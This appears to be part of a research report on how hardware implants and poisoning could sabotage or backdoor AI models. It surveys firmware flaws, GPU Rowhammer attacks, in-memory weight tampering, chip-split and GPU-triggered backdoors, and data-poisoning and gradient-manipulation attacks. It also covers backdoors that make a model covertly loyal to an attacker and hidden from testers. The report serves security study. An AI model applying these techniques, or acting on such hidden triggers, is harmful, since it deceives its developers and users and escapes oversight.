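NVIDIA published several bulletins in 2025 and 2026 about flaws in ConnectX NICs and BlueField DPUs. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the flaw descriptions in records including *CVE-2025-23256* (2025), *CVE-2025-23262* (2025), *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) and *CVE-2025-23351* (2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) covers a flaw with the same description as CVE-2025-23351, and Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* covers a flaw in the software that connects virtual machines to the network. The table gives severity scores out of 10.

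| Disclosed | Product | What an attacker needs | What the attacker could do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | BlueField | Local access to the management interface | Change the configuration, and possibly data | 8.7 |
| September 2025 | ConnectX | Local access to the management interface | Change the configuration, and possibly data | 6.3 |
| October 2025 | Both | High privileges | Run code through a management flaw | 6.7 |
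| July 2026 (two flaws) | Both | Access to a virtual function | Run code on the card | 9.0 |
| July 2026 | BlueField-3 | A low-privilege account in a virtual machine | Run code | 9.0 |

A virtual function is a share of a card that a virtual machine can use as if it were a whole card. The July 2026 flaws are therefore most dangerous in clouds, where strangers share hardware. A company training its own model may not share hardware with strangers, but it may run code it doesn't fully trust, such as outside software packages or programs written by the model. If that code runs in a virtual machine with access to one of these cards, it might be able to take over the card.

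An attacker who can run code on a card may not be able to leave an implant there. If the card checks its firmware each time it starts, the attacker's code should disappear when the power goes off, unless the attacker can also defeat that check. The public descriptions of these flaws don't cover whether an attacker could make the change permanent. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* noted no reports of attacks using the September 2025 flaws, and Cyber Security News reported none for the virtual machine flaw.

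Fixes can reach servers slowly because they often pass through the server's manufacturer. Dell did not issue *DSA-2026-119*, which covers the September 2025 flaws in its PowerEdge servers, until 2026. An air gap adds further delay.

Attackers can also get in through the software that manages the hardware. In September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of physical servers, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, with a severity score of 9.8, was a login built into the software's code. An attacker who controls a tool like this may not need to alter each server separately.

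### GPUs

The GPU would be the most powerful place for an implant that tampers with training, because it holds the weights and performs the arithmetic. It is also one of the hardest places to put one. A GPU server has several kinds of firmware:

- The video BIOS prepares each GPU when the server starts. Its name comes from graphics cards, but GPUs without a screen have one too.
- Small control processors inside the GPU run firmware that the driver loads.
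- On NVIDIA's HGX boards, which hold eight GPUs, a management controller monitors the GPUs and helps update their firmware. It works much like a BMC for the GPU board.

NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running it. To install an altered version, an attacker would need a flaw in that check, NVIDIA's signing key or help from inside the company. A valid signature shows that the firmware was approved, not that it is harmless. Signing keys can also leak. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole two NVIDIA code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine. The certificates were for Windows software and could not sign GPU firmware.

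In early 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0141, a flaw in the video BIOS of its HGX boards with Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), someone with a tenant's access to a GPU could change an unsupported setting and put the GPU into a bad state. The flaw's severity score of 6.8 reflects an effect on availability only, not on confidentiality or integrity. GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation. The flaw is evidence that an attacker could stop a GPU through its firmware, but not that an attacker could make it produce wrong results.

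The same bulletin included a second flaw, CVE-2024-0114, in the HGX management controller. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025030619* (2025) lists code execution as the worst outcome of the two flaws. An attacker with administrator access to the server's BMC could use CVE-2024-0114 to become an administrator of the GPU board's controller, and NVIDIA listed data tampering among the possible results. This flaw matters more than the first to the argument about implants because an altered BMC could use it to reach the GPU board, but no public demonstration has used that route to change a calculation.

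Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports on a much larger bulletin, released on September 30, 2026, which covered 114 flaws in NVIDIA's GPU software. Of these, 98 were in the display driver, which includes some firmware. Possible effects included code execution and altered data. Operators can reinstall a driver, so a flaw there doesn't by itself give an attacker a lasting implant. Researchers have also corrupted models without altering firmware, by using Rowhammer to flip bits in GPU memory.

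### The UEFI flaw of October 2026

UEFI firmware starts the server and hands control to the operating system. An implant there could disable the operating system's defences before they start, then do whatever the operating system can do, including altering the training software. The evidence for such implants is strong. In 2018 ESET reported LoJax, an implant that attackers had written into the UEFI firmware of a victim's computer. It could survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk.

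Most server makers build their UEFI firmware from EDK II, an open-source project. On October 22, 2026, its maintainers disclosed a flaw in the code that lets a server load its operating system over the network, and gave it a severity score of 9.5. An attacker who can reach the server during a network boot can run code without a password before the operating system loads. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used the flaw in a laboratory to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot on.

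The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker has only a short time while the server starts, and must know the exact firmware version or the server will probably crash. Harper's *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (2026) concluded that the attack takes some insider knowledge. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) noted that no attacks had been reported, although exploit code was already public.

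An altered NIC or DPU inside an air-gapped cluster would already be on the network an attacker needs to reach. Companies often start servers over the network when they set up many at once. If all the servers run the same firmware version, an attacker who can study one has the information needed to attack the rest. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach working machines.

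In July 2026 ESET identified 11 old start-up programs that were known to be defective but still carried a valid Microsoft signature. *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers could use them to get around Secure Boot on almost any machine. According to *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Secure Boot was exposed for 13 of its 14 years. A flawed program's signature stays valid on a computer until the key's owner revokes it and the computer receives the revocation.

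### What closed firmware hides

The EDK II flaw survived for 18 years in code that anyone could read. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers revised the faulty code four times and that auditors and automated tests missed the flaw. In January 2024, Quarkslab's *PixieFail* disclosed nine other flaws in the same networking code, but this one remained. AI models at Google and Anthropic then found it independently within a few months of each other.

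NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of its NIC or GPU firmware. As a result, far fewer people have looked for flaws in it. In 2022, the company released the source of its main Linux GPU driver, but not of the firmware the driver loads. Much of what outsiders know comes from NVIDIA's bulletins, and NVIDIA found the virtual machine flaw in BlueField. For comparison, Binarly's *BrokenTrust* (2026) draws on a collection of 80,000 UEFI firmware images from more than ten years. The short public record of flaws in GPU firmware is therefore weak evidence that the firmware is safe.

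Operators of AI clusters can't easily make up for this by monitoring their own machines. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the networks joining accelerators lack the points where defenders would normally inspect traffic. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration in which NVIDIA and Eclypsium showed how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being detected by traditional security tools. Eclypsium sells firmware-checking tools, so it has an interest in the result, but NVIDIA has less reason to exaggerate weaknesses in AI infrastructure.

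The table compares five places where an implant could sit. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and, for the BMC, on the audits and iLOBleed. The evidence is strongest for the two devices that do not handle gradients and weakest for the GPU, which has the most direct control over the model.

| Device | Access | Persistence | Visibility to the operator | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
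| BMC | Power, start-up and other firmware; sometimes main memory | Survives a new operating system and new disks | Low, because the BMC reports its own state | Strong: an implant in use, and working exploits |
| UEFI firmware | The operating system and main memory | Survives both if the attacker rewrites the firmware chip | Moderate, because operators can read the chip with separate equipment | Strong: implants in use on ordinary computers |
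| NIC | Gradients, sometimes weights, and main memory if the IOMMU allows it | Survives both if the attacker defeats the signature check | Low, because the firmware is closed and the NIC calculates its own checksums | Moderate: takeovers of older cards, and recent flaws that let attackers run code |
| DPU | Everything a NIC can reach, plus stored data and keys it encrypts or holds | Survives both; changes to the card's Linux system are easier to make and to remove | Mixed, because operators can inspect that Linux system but not the firmware beneath it | Moderate: published attacks on similar cards, and recent flaws |
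| GPU | Weights, gradients and training data | Survives both if the attacker defeats the signature check on stored firmware | Low, because the firmware is closed | Weak: flaws that could stop a GPU or open its board's controller, but no altered firmware shown to change training |

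## Experiments that changed a trained model from the hardware beneath it

Several research groups have changed trained models' answers through the hardware beneath them, or by exploiting how that hardware does arithmetic. A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so an attacker who has a copy of the model can choose a change and test it in advance.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

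On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on its research with NVIDIA. It gave the findings to CNN first, and Lyngaas (2026) wrote in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that hackers could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. It also describes an altered model that advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign that anything was wrong.

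The attack started below the server's operating system. According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, an attacker needs control of a DPU or a BMC, and some of the server's protective settings must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. In outline, an attack of this kind works as follows:

1. The operator checks that the stored model file is genuine, usually by comparing its digital fingerprint with a recorded one.
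2. The server loads the weights into its main memory or into GPU memory.
3. The compromised device changes some of the weights there.
4. The model answers questions with the changed weights, while the stored file still passes the check.

Eclypsium calls this weakness an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). fast16 exploited the same gap by changing programs in memory but not the files on disk. Eclypsium's report also lists other targets in memory, including the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to its model. A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing it would take much less knowledge of the model than changing the weights.

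According to Garland, traditional security tools would miss the compromise. Most of these tools run on the operating system, which a DPU bypasses when it writes to memory by DMA. Reloading the model from a clean file would undo the change, but an implant in the DPU could make it again.

An NVIDIA spokesperson played down the findings, telling reporters that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Eclypsium largely agrees about the protections, since its attack needs them off, but points out that they work only if operators configure them properly. Requiring the protections to be off limits the result, but that condition is plausible because operators of GPU clusters may relax the IOMMU to gain speed.

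Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the NSA and CISA. An earlier Eclypsium talk, Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, makes the starting point more plausible. Lyakhov presented a way around Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, used it to build the first known DPU bootkit (malware that loads before the device's operating system), and then attacked the host's memory from the DPU. The flaws listed in NVIDIA's networking bulletins did not show whether an attacker could stay on a card after taking it over, but this work suggests that an attacker could on a BlueField-3.

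This is the best public evidence that an attacker could subvert a model through its hardware, because the altered models gave answers that the researchers had chosen. But the researchers acted remotely and could try a change and check the model's answers. An implant in an air-gapped cluster would have to find the right weights and change them by itself.

Attackers also have easier routes than a DPU. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker who can run ordinary malware there may not need an implant. Geller also quotes the report's warning that a subtle change could push a model towards writing insecure code, for example by weakening the checks that confirm a website is genuine. Insecure code would be harder to notice than bad medical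 advice because it often works normally.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack that works on unaltered hardware. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. A program that repeatedly accesses one row disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, and if it does so often enough before the chip refreshes those rows, some bits flip. Attackers have used this against ordinary computers for more than a decade.

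GPUs are harder to attack because they refresh their memory at least every 32 milliseconds, more often than ordinary computers do, and their memory chips may contain undisclosed defences. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, July 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU was an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. It uses GDDR6, a type of memory designed for graphics cards. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, as might happen when cloud customers share one. According to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*, the researchers got the victim's data into a vulnerable place by exploiting how the GPU reuses freed memory.

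In a Rowhammer attack on Nvidia cards with GDDR6 memory, researchers found only eight bits that they could flip, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. The models sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is no better than guessing.

A single bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. The common 16-bit format that the researchers attacked has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction f. The value of an ordinary weight is

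w = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

For a weight between −1 and 1, the highest exponent bit is normally 0. Flipping it adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, large enough to outweigh the other numbers in its layer. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by at most half, which a large model would usually tolerate. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* also attributes the loss of accuracy to a flip in the exponent.

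GPUHammer is good evidence that an attacker who knows little about a model can wreck it with a very small change. But the damage was so large that any test would have revealed it. The researchers had only eight bits to choose from, in places set by weaknesses in one particular card, so they could not have made a detailed change to a model's behaviour.

### From broken models to control of the machine

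Later attacks flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use, instead of in the model itself. A program that controls its own page tables can read and write the memory of every other program on the GPU, including a model's weights. The attacker can then make exact changes without depending on which bits happen to flip.

*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two of these attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. On an RTX 3060, a consumer card, GeForge moved from the GPU to the host's main memory and gained full control of the host. The researchers say both attacks could do the same on the RTX 6000. GPUBreach, from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, took over the host even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting flaws in NVIDIA's driver, which processes data from the GPU that the IOMMU allows through. Operators who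 rely on the IOMMU to protect the host from a compromised device would also have to trust the driver.

All these attacks were on GDDR6 memory without error-correcting code (ECC). NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence. It stores extra bits with each block of data, and the usual kind can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three or more may go unnoticed or lead to a wrong correction. According to Tom's Hardware, ECC slows machine learning tasks by around 10% and takes up 6 to 6.5% of the card's memory.

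*GPUThor* (September 2026) concluded that ECC is not a secure defence for GPUs. Its attack used irregular memory access patterns and caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs. Those earlier attacks had caused far fewer flips than the best attacks on ordinary computer memory, which caused up to 550,000 per gigabyte.

If each bit in a block of n bits flips independently with a small probability q, the chance of three flips in the same block is about n(n − 1)(n − 2)q³/6. This chance grows with the cube of q, so if q rises by a factor of 23,500 but remains small, the chance rises by a factor of about 13 trillion. Real flips aren't independent, so the exact factor means little, but a defence that stops a weak attack completely may fail against a much stronger one.

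These results do not yet extend to the memory of most training accelerators. GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and NVIDIA ships these GPUs with ECC on. Lin and colleagues also tried their attack on an A100, which has HBM, and found no bit flips. *GPUThor* compares its attack with earlier ones on GDDR memory, so its result on ECC may not hold for HBM.

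But the absence of flips on one A100 is only weak evidence that HBM is safe. The first attack on GDDR6 produced eight flips, and a little over a year later researchers had produced thousands of times as many. Researchers at ETH Zurich have also used Rowhammer to flip bits in HBM2, an older generation, with programmable test boards that gave them direct control of the memory. An attacker working through a GPU has less control, so it remains unclear whether a program on an accelerator can access the memory in the right pattern quickly enough to flip bits.

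In an air-gapped cluster, Rowhammer attacks would mainly come from malicious software, which might arrive in a package the company installs. An implant in the GPU would not need Rowhammer, since the GPU already writes to its own memory. Bit flips also happen by accident, so operators who found a single damaged weight would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### A backdoor split between a model and a chip

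An ordinary backdoor is entirely in a model's weights, so defenders usually look for one by examining the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it.

The researchers changed the weights slightly so that up to three neurons respond unusually strongly when the attacker's trigger appears in an image. On a clean chip, the model still classifies that image correctly. The altered chip contains one circuit that detects this response and another that changes the model's final answer. A company that tested the model on other hardware would find no misbehaviour, even if it tried the trigger.

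The attack succeeded every time on three sets of small images, which showed handwritten digits, traffic signs and common objects, and was nearly as successful on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell, and the altered models passed the leading tests for backdoors. The added circuits increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%, which Amgain and colleagues consider too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation.

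That last judgement is weaker than the others because Amgain and colleagues did not run hardware tests. They argued that such tests would be impractical because there are too many possible inputs to try, and measuring such small differences in power would probably require special sensors on the chip. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has shown that an expert with a clean chip for comparison would miss the circuits.

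HAMLOCK supports the idea that an implant can work without outside commands, because the circuits respond to the data passing through the chip. Amgain and colleagues note that the circuits could also stay inactive for months. An operator would then see what looked like an occasional hardware fault.

The set-up that Amgain and colleagues studied differs greatly from an AI training cluster. They looked at custom chips for small devices and explicitly excluded GPUs. Their attacker controls the chip's design or manufacture and has full access to the finished model. In one scenario, the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already altered. In the other, the victim trains a clean model and sends it to the chip maker to install, and the chip maker alters it. An AI company that buys standard GPUs has no reason to give NVIDIA its weights to install.

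The attack is hard to carry out without access to the model. Amgain and colleagues paired a hardware monitor with a model that had learned an ordinary backdoor from poisoned training data. No single neuron gave a clear enough signal for a simple circuit to recognise. Watching many neurons would have needed a larger circuit, which testers could find more easily. An attacker who altered a chip before the victim trained the model would face this problem, because the neurons to watch would not exist yet.

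### Models that give different answers on different GPUs

Even hardware that nobody has tampered with doesn't always produce the same answer. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and different GPUs add in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

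Differences this small rarely change a model's answer, because the top answer usually outscores the next by a much wider margin. Möller and colleagues adjusted models' weights until two categories scored almost equally for one chosen image. They then made tiny further changes, and reordered some of the weights, until the model classified the image differently on two types of GPU. The GPU type acts as the trigger, so the image needs no special mark.

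The researchers tested three image models on five GPU set-ups, one of which was a partitioned A100. They ran the attack 100 times for each pair of set-ups, using randomly chosen images. It worked at least 94% of the time, except for one model on the ordinary and partitioned A100, where the results were identical to the last bit and left no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

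The attack also survived small changes to the image. It was less effective when Möller and colleagues tried to hide several images in one model. Success rates stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack failed for larger sets. The technique therefore suits an attacker who wants a few specific mistakes, such as making a camera system misidentify one person's photograph, rather than one who wants to change a model's general behaviour. The researchers also tested defences and reported positive results.

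These experiments matter for detecting implants, but they are not evidence about implants themselves, because nobody altered the hardware. If a company tests a model on one type of GPU and runs it for customers on another, the tests may miss a fault that appears only on the second type. Repeating a training step on different hardware is also an imperfect check, because the operator must accept small differences as normal and a careful attacker could try to keep a change within that margin.

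### Why these results do not carry over to training

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that an implant shipped before training would lack.

| Experiment | What the attacker had | What an implant shipped before training would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium and NVIDIA | Control of a DPU or BMC, some protections off, and a finished model to alter | Knowledge of which weights to change |
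| *GPUHammer* | A program on the victim's GPU, with ECC off | Little, if the aim is only to break the model |
| Amgain and colleagues | Full access to the model and to the making of the chip | The altered neurons that the circuit has to watch |
| Möller and colleagues | Full access to the model, and the types of GPU that the victim uses | The altered model, which is the whole attack |

Changing a model's weights during training has a less predictable effect, because later steps might undo the change or build on it. Comparing copies of the model can also reveal a change to one copy's weights, but not an error introduced into a gradient before averaging. An attacker who wants to shape what a model learns would therefore probably interfere with gradients or data, which none of these experiments did.

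Model size is another obstacle. A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more during training, so an implant in one GPU could reach only a fraction of the model directly. Most models in the published experiments were image classifiers small enough to fit on one GPU.

An attack on a running model also affects only the machines it runs on. If the altered hardware stays inside the training cluster, customers who run the model on other machines will get its normal answers. The implant could still distort the tests the company runs in the cluster before release. For example, it might make a model look less capable than it is, and the company might then hold back a good model or spend months looking for a mistake in its training methods.

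The changes could leave the cluster in a saved copy of the model. When training ends, the weights in memory are saved as the final checkpoint, which the company takes out of the cluster and uses. An implant that altered the weights just before they were saved would not have to influence training at all. If the company recorded the file's digital fingerprint only afterwards, every later check against it would confirm the altered version as genuine. An implant could easily break the model this way, but the damage would be obvious. To subvert the model, the implant would have to work out, inside the cluster and without help, how to change a model that the implant's maker had never seen.

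## Theory and experiments on steering a training run

Nobody has published an experiment in which altered hardware steered the training of a large language model. Evidence on whether this is possible comes from research on poisoned data, cryptography and faulty machines, mostly with much smaller models.

### Five goals in order of difficulty

An attacker might use an implant to:

1. **Crash the run.** Any large error will do.
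2. **Slow the run.** The delays have to look like ordinary trouble, or the operators will search for the cause.
3. **Degrade the model.** The errors have to outlast later training, which tends to correct them, and stay small enough to escape notice.
4. **Plant a simple backdoor.** The errors have to teach the model one chosen response to one chosen trigger.
5. **Plant a lasting loyalty.** The model has to serve the attacker in situations that nobody planned for, and hide this from testers.

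This order reflects a judgement about how much the attacker must know and how precise the change must be. Banerjee and Aarne also rank sabotage as easier than subversion, and loyalties as the hardest. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) write that attackers who get into an AI system may simply want to slow it or make it less accurate. They think such attacks are often more practical than attacks on the mathematics of the model.

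### How little poisoned text a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

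The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Frontier models are much larger, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, but nothing in the experiment suggests that size helps the defender.

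Gibberish is of little use to an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to use poison to produce a more dangerous response, running a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once.

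When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. The more effective trigger worked on 51.9% of prompts for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

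That 0.1% came to about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much poison as the 250 documents contained. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked with about 500,000 tokens. A useful backdoor may therefore need much more poison than a crude one to work reliably.

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on data in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues called their evidence on backdoors suggestive but inconclusive. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion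 weights as in one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another experiment from the 2023 paper.

A backdoor also has to survive the later stages of training, and results conflict on whether it does. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model that survived three further stages of clean training almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues found that more clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, switched off a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. These experiments used different backdoors, planted at different stages, so they don't yet give a general rule. An attacker who could act only once, early in training, could not count on the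 backdoor lasting.

### Changing the order of the data

The attackers in those experiments controlled the content of the training data, but *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that controlling its order can be enough to steer a training run.

Order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Suppose the cluster trains on batch A and then on batch B, and let a(w) and b(w) be their gradients at weights w. After both steps the weights are approximately

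w − η[a(w) + b(w)] + η²H_b a(w),

where η is the learning rate and H_b describes how B's gradient changes as the weights change. If B comes first, the last term is η²H_a b(w) instead. The difference is tiny because η is small, but an attacker who chooses the order throughout training can make many such differences add up.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on small models. An image classifier that normally scored about 90% scored about 79% when they reordered whole batches, and no more than 31% when they also regrouped the images within batches. Reordering whole batches hardly affected a model that sorted news articles, but most ways of regrouping the articles seriously harmed it. In another test, they disrupted a single pass through the images, and accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower 90 passes later.

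They also planted backdoors by choosing which ordinary images the model saw together. The better of their two triggers worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% of the time without it. The other barely beat chance when the attacker had no access. Conventional poisoned images worked more than 99% of the time.

This data-ordering attack could run in the operating system, the storage software or the disk itself, which makes it the closest published parallel to an implant in a storage device. But when the attacker had no access to the target model, they trained a smaller substitute alongside it to work out which order would do the most harm, and a disk's controller has far too little computing power to do that for a large language model. The attacker also watched one full pass through the data before starting, whereas language models usually see most of their training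 text only once or a few times. An operator who records how the software chose the order can check it afterwards.

### Backdoors that no test can find

If someone planted a backdoor, the company might be unable to find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that undetectable backdoors exist, under standard assumptions about which problems no efficient algorithm can solve. They considered a customer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier, such as a model that approves or rejects loans.

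One of their proofs applies to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, so only someone with a secret key can produce inputs that set off the backdoor. A tester without the key can't find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ. This guarantee covers only testers who can query the model but can't inspect its weights.

The other proof covers testers who have the weights and all the training data. The dishonest company uses genuine data and follows the agreed training procedure, but tampers with the random numbers the procedure needs. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other training methods, and it doesn't cover the much deeper networks behind language models.

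The second proof is relevant to hardware because an implant might be able to tamper with random numbers. But the proof assumes an attacker who runs the whole training procedure and designs the tampering for a known model. A fairly simple countermeasure is for the customer to supply the random numbers. An AI company could do much the same by recording the starting number from which its software generates the rest, then recomputing them on a separate machine.

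*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned data can't have this kind of protection. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can train a working detector the same way. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the poisoned data can't plant the backdoor. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

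The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and a company that suspects nothing won't have any. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that attackers plant through random numbers or by changing the weights directly. An implant in a GPU might use either method, so Kaneko's result offers little reassurance about GPUs.

### One faulty machine among many

Because averaging divides one copy's error by N, a cluster with N copies of the model has some protection against a single altered device. However, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging can't tolerate even one machine that may send anything. Suppose an attacker who controls copy N wants the average to equal some chosen u. The copy sends

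g_N = Nu − (g₁ + … + g_{N−1}),

and the average of all N gradients is then exactly u.

To do this, the attacker must know every other copy's gradient and submit a very large false one. With 1,000 copies, moving the average by the length of one ordinary gradient takes an error 1,000 times that length. Operators normally log the size of gradients and would probably notice. The proof shows that one machine could wreck a run, but it is weak evidence that one could steer it in secret.

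A small error that always points the same way is harder to notice. Gradients vary at random because each copy sees different data. If σ is the size of this variation in one copy, the random part of the averages adds up to roughly σ√(T/N) over T steps. A constant error e from one copy adds up to Te/N, which is larger by a factor of (e/σ)√(T/N). With 1,000 copies, 100,000 steps and an error as large as σ, the error would add up to ten times the random variation. This overstates the danger, because later steps counteract any change that makes predictions worse. But it suggests that averaging protects less well against a persistent error than against a brief one.

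In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg tested small, consistent errors on image models. By controlling 20% of the machines, they cut one model's accuracy by 50%, and they planted backdoors in others without reducing accuracy. These errors also defeated several methods for discarding suspicious gradients, including the one Blanchard and colleagues had proposed.

An attacker who altered one board in a thousand would fall far short of 20%. But a malicious firmware update could reach every network card in the cluster, and if all N copies add the same error e, the average shifts by e.

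A network card's position can also weaken the protection. In a ring, each card forwards partial sums, and the last sums it forwards include almost every copy's gradient. Changing one of those sums by 1% changes the average by nearly 1%. But each card handles these nearly complete sums for only about 1/N of the weights, so a single altered card could affect only a small part of the model this way.

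### Weights that only one device holds

Averaging gives no protection where a device holds the only copy of some weights. This is common in frontier runs, which split the model across many accelerators. Companies often place successive groups of layers on different machines, and each machine passes its results to the next. They may also have each accelerator store and update only its own share of the weights, then send that share to the others. If an implant changes the share, the error is not divided by N, and there is no second copy to compare it with.

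Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split a language model with 1 billion weights into four stages in this way and gave the attacker control of the second, which handles only numbers, never readable text. While the other stages trained normally on conversations about finance, the attacker planted a backdoor whose trigger switched off the model's safety training. With the trigger, the model answered 94% of harmful requests. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of them.

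The attack barely affected the model's loss, the measure of error that companies track during training. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct tampering with weights a lower priority partly because it causes sharp rises in the loss, and they give the examples of setting weights to zero or changing them at random. Their argument holds for such crude tampering, but the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues shows that a carefully chosen change may not appear in the loss at all.

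Better monitoring may help. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) explain that defences designed for averaged gradients don't work between stages, because each stage passes on its errors and later stages can amplify them. They placed trusted checkers between the stages to compare each machine's output with a running average. In runs with up to 176 machines and models of up to 4 billion weights, the checkers caught most strong tampering, and the tampering they missed had little effect on the loss.

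Those tests covered attempts to disrupt training, not to plant backdoors, so a small effect on the loss doesn't show that the missed tampering would be harmless. The method also needs an initial period in which every machine follows the training protocol, and operators could not be sure of that if implants were present from the start.

### What an implant would have to know

The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' study never saw any text but had two advantages that an implant built before a frontier run would lack. The run began from a published model, so the attacker could prepare the change beforehand on an identical copy. The attacker also knew exactly which layers the second stage would hold.

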